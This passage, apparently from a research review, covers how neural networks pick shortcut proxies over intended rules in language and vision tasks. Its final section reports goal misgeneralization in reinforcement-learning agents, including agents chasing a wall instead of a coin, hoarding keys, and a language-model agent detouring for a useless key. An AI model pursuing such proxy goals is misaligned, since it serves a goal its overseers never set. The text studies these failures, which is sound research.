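| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Each row covers 1,000 pairs, so luck in the choice of pairs could explain differences of a few percentage points at most. Such luck often accounts for most of the differences on ordinary test sets. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned BERT 1,000 times on another set of sentence pairs. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points, which the paper estimated would fall to 0.21 with unlimited test pairs.

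The runs on HANS seem to have reached different kinds of solution. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), Juneja and colleagues found that runs relying on overlap and runs using syntax lay in separate basins of the loss. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the network is about equally likely to reach many such solutions, so small accidents decide which one it reaches. The problem was still present in *UNMASK* (2026), where BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% ± 9.8 on the non-entailed overlap pairs.

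This spread is a problem for every measure that assigns one fixed score to a cue, because such a measure could at best predict how often runs adopt each rule. Each rule had the same number of straight pieces, program length and sensitivity in all 100 runs. Each cue was also equally decodable before fine-tuning in every run, because all runs started from the same BERT. Learning speed might differ between runs, since the order of the examples affects what a network learns first, but nobody measured it here.

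No run did well on passives. None averaged more than 14% accuracy on pairs whose hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise, such as the premise "The doctor near the actor danced" and the hypothesis "The actor danced".

### Moving the right auxiliary

MNLI is a large collection of natural text, so researchers cannot fully control which rules fit it. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, used artificial English sentences instead. Their networks turned statements into questions, for example "The dogs do bark" into "Do the dogs bark?" Two rules fitted every training question:

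- **Hierarchical rule.** Move the main verb's auxiliary (its helping verb) to the front.
- **Linear rule.** Move the first auxiliary to the front.

The hierarchical rule turns "The dogs that don't bark do sleep" into "Do the dogs that don't bark sleep?", while the linear rule turns it into "Don't the dogs that bark do sleep?" During training, statements like this appeared only in a second task, in which the networks had to copy a statement unchanged.

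McCoy and colleagues scored the first word of each question. A score of 100% means the network always followed the hierarchical rule, and a score near 0% means it almost always followed the linear rule. The table gives the median of 100 runs for three kinds of recurrent network. Some networks could also attend to earlier words by position or by content.

| Network | No attention | Attention by position | Attention by content |
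|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

Compared with attention by position, attention by content made simple networks more hierarchical but GRUs more linear. As with the rules that Kharitonov and Chaabouni compared, which rule a network adopted depended on details of the architecture. For example, a GRU keeps its internal values between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's memory can grow without limit, which helps it count words. When the experimenters limited the memory of an LSTM with attention by position, its score rose from 5% to 43%. When they removed the limit from a GRU with the same attention, its score fell from 78% to 54%. Counting probably makes the linear rule easier because it tracks word order.

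Scores again varied with the seed, from 17% to 90% for simple networks with content-based attention. Only networks built around the correct parse tree of each sentence tended to apply the hierarchical rule both on questions and on a second task, changing past-tense verbs to the present.

### Transformers that switch late

Transformers also tended to adopt the linear rule in early experiments, but the experimenters may have stopped training too soon. In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) continued training for 300,000 steps. Average accuracy on questions where the rules conflict was below 40% when accuracy on ordinary questions stopped improving, but it later reached about 80%. Transformers of medium depth succeeded most often, and very shallow or deep ones rarely did. The way the medium ones processed sentences was also closest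 to that of a network that combines words into phrases along a tree.

A late switch is surprising if a network keeps whichever cue it learns first. The linear rule already answers every training question, so gradient starvation should leave little pressure to learn another. In *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) found that the training objective may explain the switch. Murty and colleagues had trained their transformers as language models, which predict every word of the statement as well as the question. Most earlier experimenters had counted only errors in the question during training.

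Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammar tasks, and only language modelling consistently led to the hierarchical rule. It averaged 76% on English questions. GRUs also learned the hierarchical rule when trained as language models, but not when trained only on the question. Errors in predicting the statements may keep changing the network after it gets all the questions right.

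Transformers trained only to produce the output sentence seemed to be an exception, because they scored well at changing verbs from past to present. But the subject was always the first noun in those sentences, so the test could not distinguish the hierarchical rule from a third rule, "agree with the first noun". A linear classifier could read grammatical categories from the language models with 99% accuracy but from these transformers with only 50%, so they had probably not learned the hierarchical rule.

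Ahuja and colleagues looked for both the linear and the hierarchical rule inside one network. They took a transformer after 15,000 steps, when it scored 30% on conflicting questions, and switched off selected attention heads without changing any other weights. With only the hierarchical subset of heads active, the network scored 100% on those questions, and with only the linear subset it scored 0%. The linear subset appeared after about 6,000 steps and the hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole network scored only 5%. Both usually remained until the end of training. The same procedure failed on untrained networks, so it did not create the rules.

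Similarly, *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) found that switching off single attention heads barely changed accuracy on familiar inputs but raised or lowered accuracy on new kinds of input, depending on the head. As with decodable cues, finding a rule inside a network does not show that the network follows it.

### Comparing the lengths of grammars

A language model has to predict whole sentences, and Ahuja and colleagues argue that a hierarchical grammar may describe them more briefly than a linear grammar, even though the linear rule "move the first auxiliary" sounds simpler than a rule about main verbs. A linear grammar builds a sentence strictly from left to right, so it needs separate rules for the same kind of phrase in different places, while a hierarchical grammar can reuse one rule.

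They tested this on a simpler task, in which a transformer had to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "My zebra by the yaks swims". They wrote a hierarchical grammar, in which the verb agrees with its subject, and a linear one, in which it agrees with the most recent noun. For a grammar $G$ and a set of sentence types $D$, the total cost is

$$-\log P(G) - \log P(D \mid G)$$

The first term is larger for grammars with more symbols and rules, and the second is larger for grammars that fit the data badly. The grammar with the lowest total has the highest posterior probability. This is the same trade-off as in the two-part code. For comparison, they added a "one-state" grammar, which lets any kind of word follow any other, and a grammar that lists every sentence type.

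| Grammar | Cost of grammar, 120 types | Cost of data, 120 types | Total, 120 types | Total, 12 types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 367 | 639 | **1,006** | 203 |
| Linear | 619 | 616 | 1,235 | 220 |
| List of sentence types | 4,567 | 574 | 5,141 | 311 |
| One-state | 58 | 2,297 | 2,355 | **172** |

The hierarchical grammar ranked first on the data with 120 sentence types, and transformers trained on those types followed the hierarchical rule almost perfectly. With 12 types, the one-state grammar ranked first, and six-layer transformers showed no preference between the other two rules.

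This is one of the few direct tests of description length, and the result with 120 types supports that account. The result with 12 types is harder to interpret. The hierarchical grammar still had a lower total description length than the linear one, so comparing only those two would have predicted a hierarchical preference. A lack of preference on new sentences does not show that a network chose the one-state grammar, because a network using that grammar would also ignore agreement in familiar sentences. Depth also mattered, since two-layer transformers followed the linear rule on the same 12 types.

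The scores, where lower is better, also depend on how well the researchers wrote the grammars. When they used an algorithm to merge redundant symbols, the hierarchical grammar's lead on the larger dataset shrank from 229 to 67. The linear grammar didn't have the best score on either dataset, so the experiment didn't test whether transformers would follow a linear grammar that did.

In *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks*, DuSell and Cotterell (2025) argue that simplicity always depends on how the learner represents rules. They gave networks a stack, a memory that returns the most recently stored item first, which helps track nested phrases. Some of these networks clearly preferred the hierarchical rule for questions. One type got the entire hierarchical question right 32% of the time on average, compared with a typical 0% in earlier work.

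### The sentences that decide the rule

The copying task strongly affects which rule a transformer applies to questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) kept the questions the same and changed only the statements the model had to copy. Some statements were *centre-embedded*, with a clause between the subject and its verb, as in "The dogs that don't bark do sleep". In others the extra clause came at the end, as in "The dogs do chase the cat that does sleep".

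Fifty transformers were trained on each dataset. They strongly favoured the hierarchical rule when all the copied statements were centre-embedded, but none of them learned it when no copied statements were centre-embedded. Every transformer answered ordinary questions perfectly in both cases.

A likely reason is that the network has to retain information about the subject across the embedded clause to predict the verb in a centre-embedded sentence. In the other sentences, the verb follows soon after its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict it. Neither kind of statement shows how to form a question, but training on centre-embedded ones encourages the network to track structure that the hierarchical rule also needs.

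Mixing the two kinds of statements made the result much less predictable. With 10% simpler statements, some runs settled on giving only hierarchical answers, and others on giving none. Many kept switching, although their accuracy on ordinary questions stayed stable. Qin and colleagues found that in every run with stable results on the conflicting questions, the model consistently followed one of the two rules.

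The variety of sentence structures also mattered. With fewer than 5 different centre-embedded structures to copy, transformers applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had seen. With 5 to 20 they were unstable, and with 50 or more they reliably adopted the hierarchical rule.

Qin and colleagues object that the grammar comparison doesn't explain why transformers learn the hierarchical rule only after a delay, or why seeds differ. A defender could reply that the two grammars might score nearly the same on a mixed dataset, so chance would determine which one a model learns. Nobody has calculated these scores for question formation, so it is unclear whether this is true. If the scores differed greatly, it would be hard to explain why the seeds divide so evenly.

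Networks may also learn something less abstract from such sentences than a preference for hierarchy. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on one language and then on English text without the sentences that distinguish agreement with the subject from agreement with the nearest noun. They compared models that had seen such sentences in the first language with models that had not.

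On one test of English agreement, where guessing scores 50%, seeing these sentences raised accuracy by 5.5 percentage points when the first language was also English. The gain was 1.7 points for German, 1.0 for Russian and 0.5 for Japanese. Even with English as the first language, the benefit disappeared when the experimenters gave the same words different token numbers in the two stages. The benefit therefore depended on shared vocabulary, which should not be true of an abstract preference for hierarchical rules.

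### Larger language models

Large language models have seen vast numbers of disambiguating sentences, so experiments on them provide less evidence about how a network chooses between two rules that fit its training data equally well. They can still show whether models rely on word overlap. In *JustLogic* (2025), a model decides whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given a paragraph. A simple rule based on word overlap and negation scores 71.8%. On questions where overlap cannot help, the weaker models did substantially worse but GPT-5.5 did only slightly worse, and its lead over Llama3-70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 percentage points. Stronger models seem to rely less on the shortcut, though these models differ in too many ways to say why.

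*Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accuracy on inference tends to rise with word overlap. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because pairs with more overlap may be easier.

The random seed can still change conclusions about grammar in models with 3 billion parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training a model on artificial strings of brackets before ordinary text would improve its grammar. The effect on a standard grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 percentage points across three seeds. The average gain on other tasks varied much less, from 1.7 to 1.9 points. The differences between seeds are much smaller than those on HANS, but the grammar test measures general performance rather than a choice between two rules.

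Large models also differ in how easily syntactic information can be decoded from them. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), small classifiers decoded it with 98.6% accuracy from one version of Qwen3 but only 56.9% from one version of Gemma 4.

### Why the linear rule comes first

Networks plausibly prefer the linear rule early in training because they can learn it faster. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How transformers learn structured data*, trained transformers on artificial sequences with a tree structure and found that they learned relationships between nearby items first, then between increasingly distant ones. *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) similarly reports that transformers learned to predict the last item from its closest neighbour in the tree before they could use the whole context. The linear rule needs only word order, so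 a network can use it before learning how phrases fit together. In the original version of the question task, every run that Qin and colleagues tracked had reached 0% on conflicting questions by the time its training loss levelled off.

How quickly a network learns each rule on the questions alone does not predict the later switch, because the faster-learned rule often loses. To predict the final rule, the account would have to include everything else the network is learning, such as how to continue a centre-embedded statement. It would also have to explain why runs that differ only in their random seed can settle on different rules. One test would be to extract the linear and hierarchical subnetworks early in each of many runs and check whether the one that forms sooner, or fits the training data better at that point, predicts the run's final rule.

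## How many disambiguating examples move a network off a proxy

BERT mostly kept its word-overlap shortcut even though MNLI contained 261 exceptions to it. The number of disambiguating examples needed to change a network's cue measures how strongly the network prefers that cue, and it can distinguish two networks that both follow the proxy on every conflict image or sentence. In principle, description length predicts this number. The measured numbers range from zero to more than a thousand, and even that many left part of the shortcut in place.

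### A worked dose

Suppose the intended rule takes 200 bits more to state than the proxy rule and is always right, while the two cues disagree on a fraction $p$ of the training examples. A network that follows the proxy does best by giving the proxy's label a probability of $1-p$, so that its confidence matches its accuracy. Correcting its errors then costs, on average,

$$H(p) = p\log_2\frac{1}{p} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-p}$$

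bits per example. By Marty and colleagues' crossover formula, the intended rule gives the shorter total once these costs add up to 200 bits, which takes $200/H(p)$ examples.

| Cues disagree on | Cost per example (bits) | Examples at the switch | Disambiguating examples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.469 | 426 | 43 |
| 1% | 0.0808 | 2,475 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | about 17,500 | 18 |
| 0.01% | 0.00147 | about 135,800 | 14 |

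As exceptions become rarer, the network needs more data overall but fewer exceptions. A proxy that is nearly always right makes the network more confident, so each exception adds more to the loss, about 8 bits at a rate of 1% and 11 bits at 0.1%. The 200-bit figure is arbitrary, and doubling it would double the numbers in the last two columns. Marty and colleagues found that real networks switch gradually, so a measured dose is roughly the middle of a transition.

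### Pre-training lowers the dose

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) made the most systematic measurements in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They used RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, and 20 pairs of cues in English sentences. In one pair, the intended cue was whether the main verb ended in "-ing", and the proxy was whether the sentence contained the word "the". They pre-trained their own versions of RoBERTa on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each version on 10,000 sentences, of which 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% were disambiguating.

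The second column of the table gives the dose at which the intended cue began to win overall, and the third converts that dose into bits using the formula above. In 10,000 examples, encoding the exceptions to a proxy would take 114, 295 and 808 bits at the three rates.

| Words of pre-training | Disambiguating examples at the switch | Implied extra cost of the intended rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
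| 1 million | not complete at 100 | over 808 |
| 10 million or 100 million | between 30 and 100 | 295 to 808 |
| 1 billion | between 10 and 30 | 114 to 295 |
| about 30 billion | already partly switched at 0 | near 0 |

Most of these networks could detect the intended cue long before they preferred it. When only one cue predicted the label, nearly all of them learned it well, although those with less than 100 million words of pre-training had trouble with two of the four grammatical cues. So a network that can learn a cue accurately may still need dozens of exceptions before it uses that cue. This fits Marty and colleagues' suggestion that pre-training reduces the penalty on complex rules. But nobody has measured the code lengths of both cues in these networks, so the last column remains to be checked.

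The results also varied widely between pairs, which the averages don't show. Most of the networks ignored sentence length even without exceptions, but they had a strong bias toward classifying by whether a sentence was in title case. When title case competed with irregular past-tense verbs, the public RoBERTa needed 10 exceptions, and the versions trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100. The version trained on 1 million words eventually stopped following title case but never adopted the verb rule.

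In later results on the same test, a small amount of text was also rarely enough. Most entries in the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on limited data, preferred the surface cues, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). One entry, ELC-BERT, sometimes preferred the grammatical cues more strongly than Llama 2 did, so architecture matters too. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) concludes that models can hardly acquire a preference for grammatical cues from fewer than 100 million words. It also notes that the BabyLM organisers dropped the test from later rounds.

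### Some exceptions work better than others

Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, tried to stop BERT relying on the overlap shortcut by adding counterexamples to MNLI's 297,000 training pairs. They took a sentence such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" as the premise, swapped its subject and object to make the hypothesis, and labelled the pair as not entailed. They fine-tuned BERT 15 times for each number of added counterexamples. The table gives accuracy on HANS. In every row but the last, the overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

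| HANS pairs | None added | 101 added | 405 added | 1,215 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Prepositional phrase | 41% | 61% | 81% | 89% |
| Relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Conjunction | 45% | 59% | 69% | 81% |
| Passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Entailed pairs (shortcut is right) | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

About 400 added examples, or 0.1% of the training set, eliminated BERT's errors on the swapped pairs and also helped with constructions that the added examples didn't contain. Min and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT already represented the relevant syntax but had not connected it to the task. If BERT had needed to learn each construction from scratch, a few hundred examples of one construction should have helped little with the others.

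The last row shows that BERT became less likely to answer "entailed" whenever the words overlapped, even when that answer was correct. It may have learned a new shortcut on passives. At the largest dose, accuracy on entailed passives fell from 100% to 67%, while accuracy on non-entailed ones was only 13%. A network that partly treats any swap of two nouns as a change of meaning would make both errors, because a correct paraphrase of a passive swaps the nouns and an incorrect one can leave them in place. However, that shortcut cannot explain the gains on conjunctions, where the nouns keep their order.

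The same number of other examples helped much less. When Min and colleagues added 1,215 false passives, such as "This small collection is contained by 16 El Grecos", average accuracy on the non-entailed overlap pairs rose from 28% to 39%, whereas the swapped sentences raised it to 73%. They suggest that the word "by" may have taught BERT to attend to word order only when such a marker was present. MNLI's own exceptions could have had so little effect for a similar reason, since a second shortcut based on negation may be easier to learn than the intended rule.

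An earlier experiment produced some very small doses that probably have this explanation. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, took models that had finished training and trained them a little longer on examples from a test they had failed. The results fell into three groups:

- **The model recovered.** One test added "and true is true" to every hypothesis, which reduces word overlap, and another added a phrase containing "not". With 100 examples, a model called ESIM made up over 90% of its lost accuracy on each test and still did well on ordinary MNLI pairs.
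- **Nothing changed.** Extra training barely helped with misspelled words or very long premises.
- **The model recovered but got worse at the original task.** ESIM needed only 100 examples to make up all its lost accuracy on questions about quantities.

In the last result, ESIM probably replaced one proxy with another rather than learning arithmetic from 100 examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules scored over 80% on that test. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95% of those were labeled "neutral".

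These doses are also hard to compare with the others because the extra training used only examples from the new test, so the old examples, in which the proxy worked, no longer reinforced it. Warstadt and colleagues, by contrast, used fine-tuning sets in which at least 99% of the examples still supported the proxy. They also built their test sentences from different templates, so a network is less likely to have passed by learning a quirk of the exceptions.

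### Doses in a more recent model

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with Tülu 3, an openly documented assistant built on Llama 3.1 that is newer and larger than BERT and RoBERTa. Its training data included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?", and the correct response was to reject the premise. Either the false premise or the form "When did X invent Y?" could serve as the cue for rejection. Tülu 3 sometimes followed the form and rejected true premises, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

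Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of true-premise and false-premise questions, with the true-premise questions serving as disambiguating examples. The models rejected fewer true premises when the training data contained fewer false-premise questions or more true-premise ones. In every case, the models still rejected over 90% of the false premises, so unlike Min and colleagues' BERT, they did not lose the correct behaviour along with the shortcut.

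The same experiment shows how few examples can create a proxy. The 250 questions were about 0.03% of roughly 940,000 training examples. However, a larger collection of about 11,000 examples trained the model to push back against users more generally, and removing that collection lowered the rate at which models rejected true premises. The number of examples needed to create a proxy therefore depends on what the model learns from the rest of the data.

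Murray and colleagues also found some support for the assumption that a network's confidence in a proxy matches its accuracy. In Tülu 3's data, the solutions to a certain kind of two-part maths problem ended with "I hope it is correct" 93% of the time. When the researchers mixed in solutions without the phrase, models' use of it fell gradually. They concluded that the model learns a probability of using the phrase. A conflict test that records only the most likely answer would miss most of such a change.

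Murray and colleagues compared three other accidental associations across versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same data. Every version learned all three associations, though the smallest learned them most consistently.

### Keeping the proxy and memorising the exceptions

A network can also memorise the exceptions one by one and keep using the proxy for everything else, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did. Memorising them does not make the two-part code shorter. In the worked example with 2,475 examples, listing which 25 are exceptions takes about 198 bits, almost exactly as many as encoding the proxy's errors would. The intended rule should therefore still give the shorter code once there are enough exceptions. Real networks, especially large ones, do not always follow this prediction.

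Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, trained networks of different sizes to recognise blonde hair in photographs of celebrities, where gender was the proxy. They gave extra weight to rare groups, such as blonde men, so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 12.4% of the training images and 25.6% of the test images in its worst group. Larger networks fit every training image, but their error on the worst test group rose above 60%. When the task was to classify birds and the background was the proxy, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while models with no training errors had at least 42.4%.

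The small networks could not memorise the heavily weighted exceptions, so following the proxy would have left them with a large loss. The large networks could avoid that loss by memorising the exceptions while still following the proxy. Small size helped only when combined with the extra weight, since without that weight networks of every size did badly on the rare groups.

Sagawa and colleagues explained the large networks' choice with a linear model whose inputs, like those in Puli and colleagues' experiment, are an intended cue, a proxy and many noise inputs. Training approaches the largest-margin classifier, which is the one with the smallest weights that still give every example a margin of at least 1, and each memorised example requires extra weight. Let $n$ be the number of training examples, $n_{\text{exc}}$ the number of exceptions to the proxy, and $\sigma^2$ the strength of the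 noise inputs. Then there are positive constants such that

$$\lVert w_{\text{proxy}}\rVert^2 \le c_1 + \frac{c_2\,n_{\text{exc}}}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \lVert w_{\text{intended}}\rVert^2 \ge \frac{c_3\,n}{\sigma^2}$$

The first bound applies to some classifier that uses the proxy and only has to memorise the exceptions. The second applies to every classifier that ignores the proxy. Such a classifier has to memorise every example on which noise makes the intended cue misleading, so the bound grows with the size of the whole training set. If exceptions are rare enough, using the proxy therefore requires smaller weights. Giving the exceptions extra weight in the loss does not change this result, because the largest-margin classifier stays the same.

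This argument depends on the noise. In the researchers' simulated data, the proxy was right 90% of the time, and the best prediction from the intended cue alone would have been right about 84% of the time. At those accuracies, encoding the labels takes 0.47 and 0.63 bits per example, so the two-part code would also select the proxy unless the proxy's rule were much longer. The result therefore does not contradict the description-length account. Puli and colleagues' experiment is harder to reconcile with that account, because their intended cue predicted the label perfectly.

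Sagawa and colleagues reduced the worst-group error of large networks by discarding training data. They kept the rarest group and randomly removed images from the others until all the groups were the same size, which left 3.4% of the celebrity photographs. This reduced the number of examples that fit the proxy without adding any exceptions. A large network trained on the remaining images had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on everything, and its average error was about the same.

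When the intended cue is noise-free, the two-part code makes the opposite prediction. Deleting agreeing examples from the set of 2,475 with 25 exceptions until 250 remain in total would raise the exceptions to 10% of the data. Each exception would then be less surprising, so encoding the proxy's errors would take 117 bits instead of 200, and the network should return to the proxy. An account based on learning speed predicts a move towards the intended cue, because the proxy would match the label 90% of the time instead of 99% and its early gradients would be weaker. The experiment would take little compute and would distinguish two accounts that usually make the same prediction.

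### The proxy remains in the network

A network that has stopped following a proxy may represent it more clearly than before. In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) tested versions of BERT trained with several methods for discouraging shortcuts. Most of these methods train a weak model to pick up the shortcut, then make BERT concentrate on examples the weak model gets wrong. This gives the existing exceptions to the shortcut more influence without adding new ones.

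They then trained a linear classifier to detect word overlap from BERT's activations and computed its prequential code length. The table gives the compression, which is the code length for random guessing divided by the measured code length. Higher compression means that overlap is easier to extract.

| Version of BERT | Compression | Accuracy on non-entailed overlap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | not tested |
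| Pre-trained only | 1.9 | not tested |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI | 3.2 | 38.9% |
| Eight debiased versions | 3.6 to 4.9 | 53.2% to 75.3% |

All eight debiased MNLI versions relied less on overlap than ordinary BERT, and overlap was easier to extract from all of them. When Mendelson and Belinkov increased the strength of one method, overlap became easier still to extract. On another dataset, however, two of the methods made overlap slightly harder to extract. Across the eight MNLI versions, the correlation between the drop in reliance on overlap and the gain in extractability was only 0.36, so the version that relied least on overlap was not reliably the one from which it was easiest to extract.

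One possible reason is that a network has to detect overlap to discount it. Whatever the cause, extractability after training is again a poor guide to reliance. The proxy may also be easy to revive, as in the experiment with overlaid textures, where a single pass through new data revived the texture cue.

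## Proxy goals in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network called an *agent* chooses actions and receives rewards instead of labels, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. When two goals earn the same reward in training, an agent that learns the proxy goal instead of the intended one may jump over pits and dodge enemies for hundreds of steps on its way to the wrong place. In most of these experiments, the researchers assumed that the proxy goal was simpler or easier to learn. Only Cruz and colleagues measured the complexity of both goals.

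### From cues to goals

A cue is a feature of a single input, while a goal guides actions across many inputs. No single picture contains the goal "move right", so an observer has to infer it from where the agent goes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same policies, or rules for choosing actions, are optimal for both throughout training. The reward then doesn't favor learning either goal over the other.

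An agent in a new environment can fail by losing its skills or by using them to pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call the second failure *goal misgeneralization*. To distinguish the two, they estimate the probability that an agent moving through a grid is heading for some square rather than reacting to whatever is in front of it according to a fixed table. In tests on artificial paths, this probability was over 99.9% when the path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and about 7% when the path mostly wandered at random.

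More skill helps with only one of these failures. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. If the reward model is wrong, improving the world model makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

### The coin and the cheese

Langosco and colleagues trained agents on modified versions of simple video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, the agent starts on the left and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It missed the coin slightly less often than an agent unable to see it would have, so the coin may have had a small influence.

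The researchers then trained new agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Randomising 2% of the levels (about 2,000 of the usual 100,000) was enough to make the agents pursue the coin much more often, and randomising more levels increased this further.

"Move right" and "go to the wall" also fit the training levels equally well, so Langosco and colleagues built an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going every time. The agent also has a *critic*, a part that estimates future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. But the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, and it barely changed when the researchers added or removed the coin.

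The actor and the critic share most of their network and learned from the same levels, yet they relied on different proxies. This is probably because the actor chooses actions, and moving right is a good action almost everywhere, while the critic has to estimate how close the reward is, which the wall indicates. A single complexity score for each goal could not predict both results.

In the second game, a mouse looked for cheese in a maze, and during training the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When the researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed randomly within a region around the corner. Agents trained with larger regions found the cheese elsewhere more often, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Small variations in the cheese's position may not help much because going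 towards the corner still nearly always leads to the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn than intended goals, either because proxies use simpler features or because they give the agent more frequent feedback. This is plausible for "move right", which doesn't require recognising a coin. But Langosco and colleagues didn't measure the linearity, decodability, description length or sensitivity of either goal, or how quickly an agent would learn each goal separately.

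### Colour, shape and colour channels

In another maze, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow line. It was then tested with a yellow gem and a red line. In 102 runs where it could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This looks like the preference for colour over shape that Hermann and Lampinen found in image classifiers.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a more specific cause. They noticed that shrinking the agent's input images made the line invisible about half the time, but the gem only about 20% of the time. They removed this difference and trained over 1,000 agents in a simpler maze.

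The agent receives each image as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is red plus green, so the agent can find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. The table shows what each channel contains when the background is black.

| Channel the agent uses | Yellow line | Red line | Green line | Yellow gem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | visible | visible | invisible | visible |
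| Green | visible | invisible | visible | visible |

An agent that uses only the green channel cannot detect the red line, so it goes to the gem and appears to choose by colour. An agent that uses the red channel detects both objects and can choose the line by its shape. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem.

They also tested agents on a red line against a green one. Roughly half the agents preferred each line, although they differed only in the random seed, which set their starting weights and training levels. The strength of an agent's preference for the green line explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the gem over the red line. Channel preference therefore explains much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour.

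Ramanauskas and Şimşek did not measure complexity, but the two channels carry almost the same information about a yellow line on a black background. The channels should therefore be about equally complex by any of the measures, and chance could determine which one an agent uses. A researcher who scored only "colour" and "shape" would miss which channel the network used.

In a different set of mazes, agents tended to follow shape more than colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object such as a red cross, and sometimes trained them further on a second object. They then offered every agent 276 pairs of objects. The choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of held-out pairs, a single score for each object correctly predicted which of the two an agent would choose more often.

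They explain these scores with a model in which each feature has a *salience*, which controls how quickly the agent comes to value it. In the simplest version, where training on one feature does not affect the value of another, feature $i$ of the goal object receives this share of the object's value:

$$\text{share}_i = \frac{s_i^2}{\sum_j s_j^2}$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's salience, and the sum covers all the features of the goal object. If shape has a salience of 2 and colour a salience of 1, then after training on a black cross, the cross shape has 80% of the value and black has 20%. The shares were the same in the two-weight model of gradient starvation, where one cue had twice the amplitude of the other.

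Now suppose the agent trains on a red cross. The shape already supplies 80% of the value it needs, so only 20% is left to learn, and red receives a fifth of that, or 4%. If the agent had trained on the red cross from the start, red would have received 20%. Brown and Young observed this effect. Their agents came to value a feature more when it appeared in both stages, and that feature kept them from valuing the new one as much.

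The full model, fitted only to agents trained on one object, also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. This supports an account based on learning speed, but Brown and Young inferred the saliences from the agents' choices and did not measure them separately. A version that ignored training order did almost as well, so the order probably explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

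### Keys and chests

The coin and the corner were perfect proxies in training, but a proxy can also be something useful that the agent comes to pursue for its own sake. In Langosco and colleagues' fourth game, each key opened one chest, and only opening chests earned a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, while test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. It sometimes tried to reach the pictures of collected keys in the corner of the screen.

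The researchers suggest that the agent learned to value keys because it comes across them more often than it receives rewards. That would make keys faster to learn to value, but the researchers didn't test this explanation by, for example, changing how often the agent found keys.

A language model can show a weak version of this behaviour without any training on the game. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, asked GPT-OSS-20B to walk to a goal square in a grid containing a useless key. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves were suboptimal, and 75% of those went towards the key. The prompt explained what keys were for, and the model's training data surely mentioned keys, so its behaviour shows that an agent can bring a proxy goal from earlier training.

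### When the proxy rarely fails

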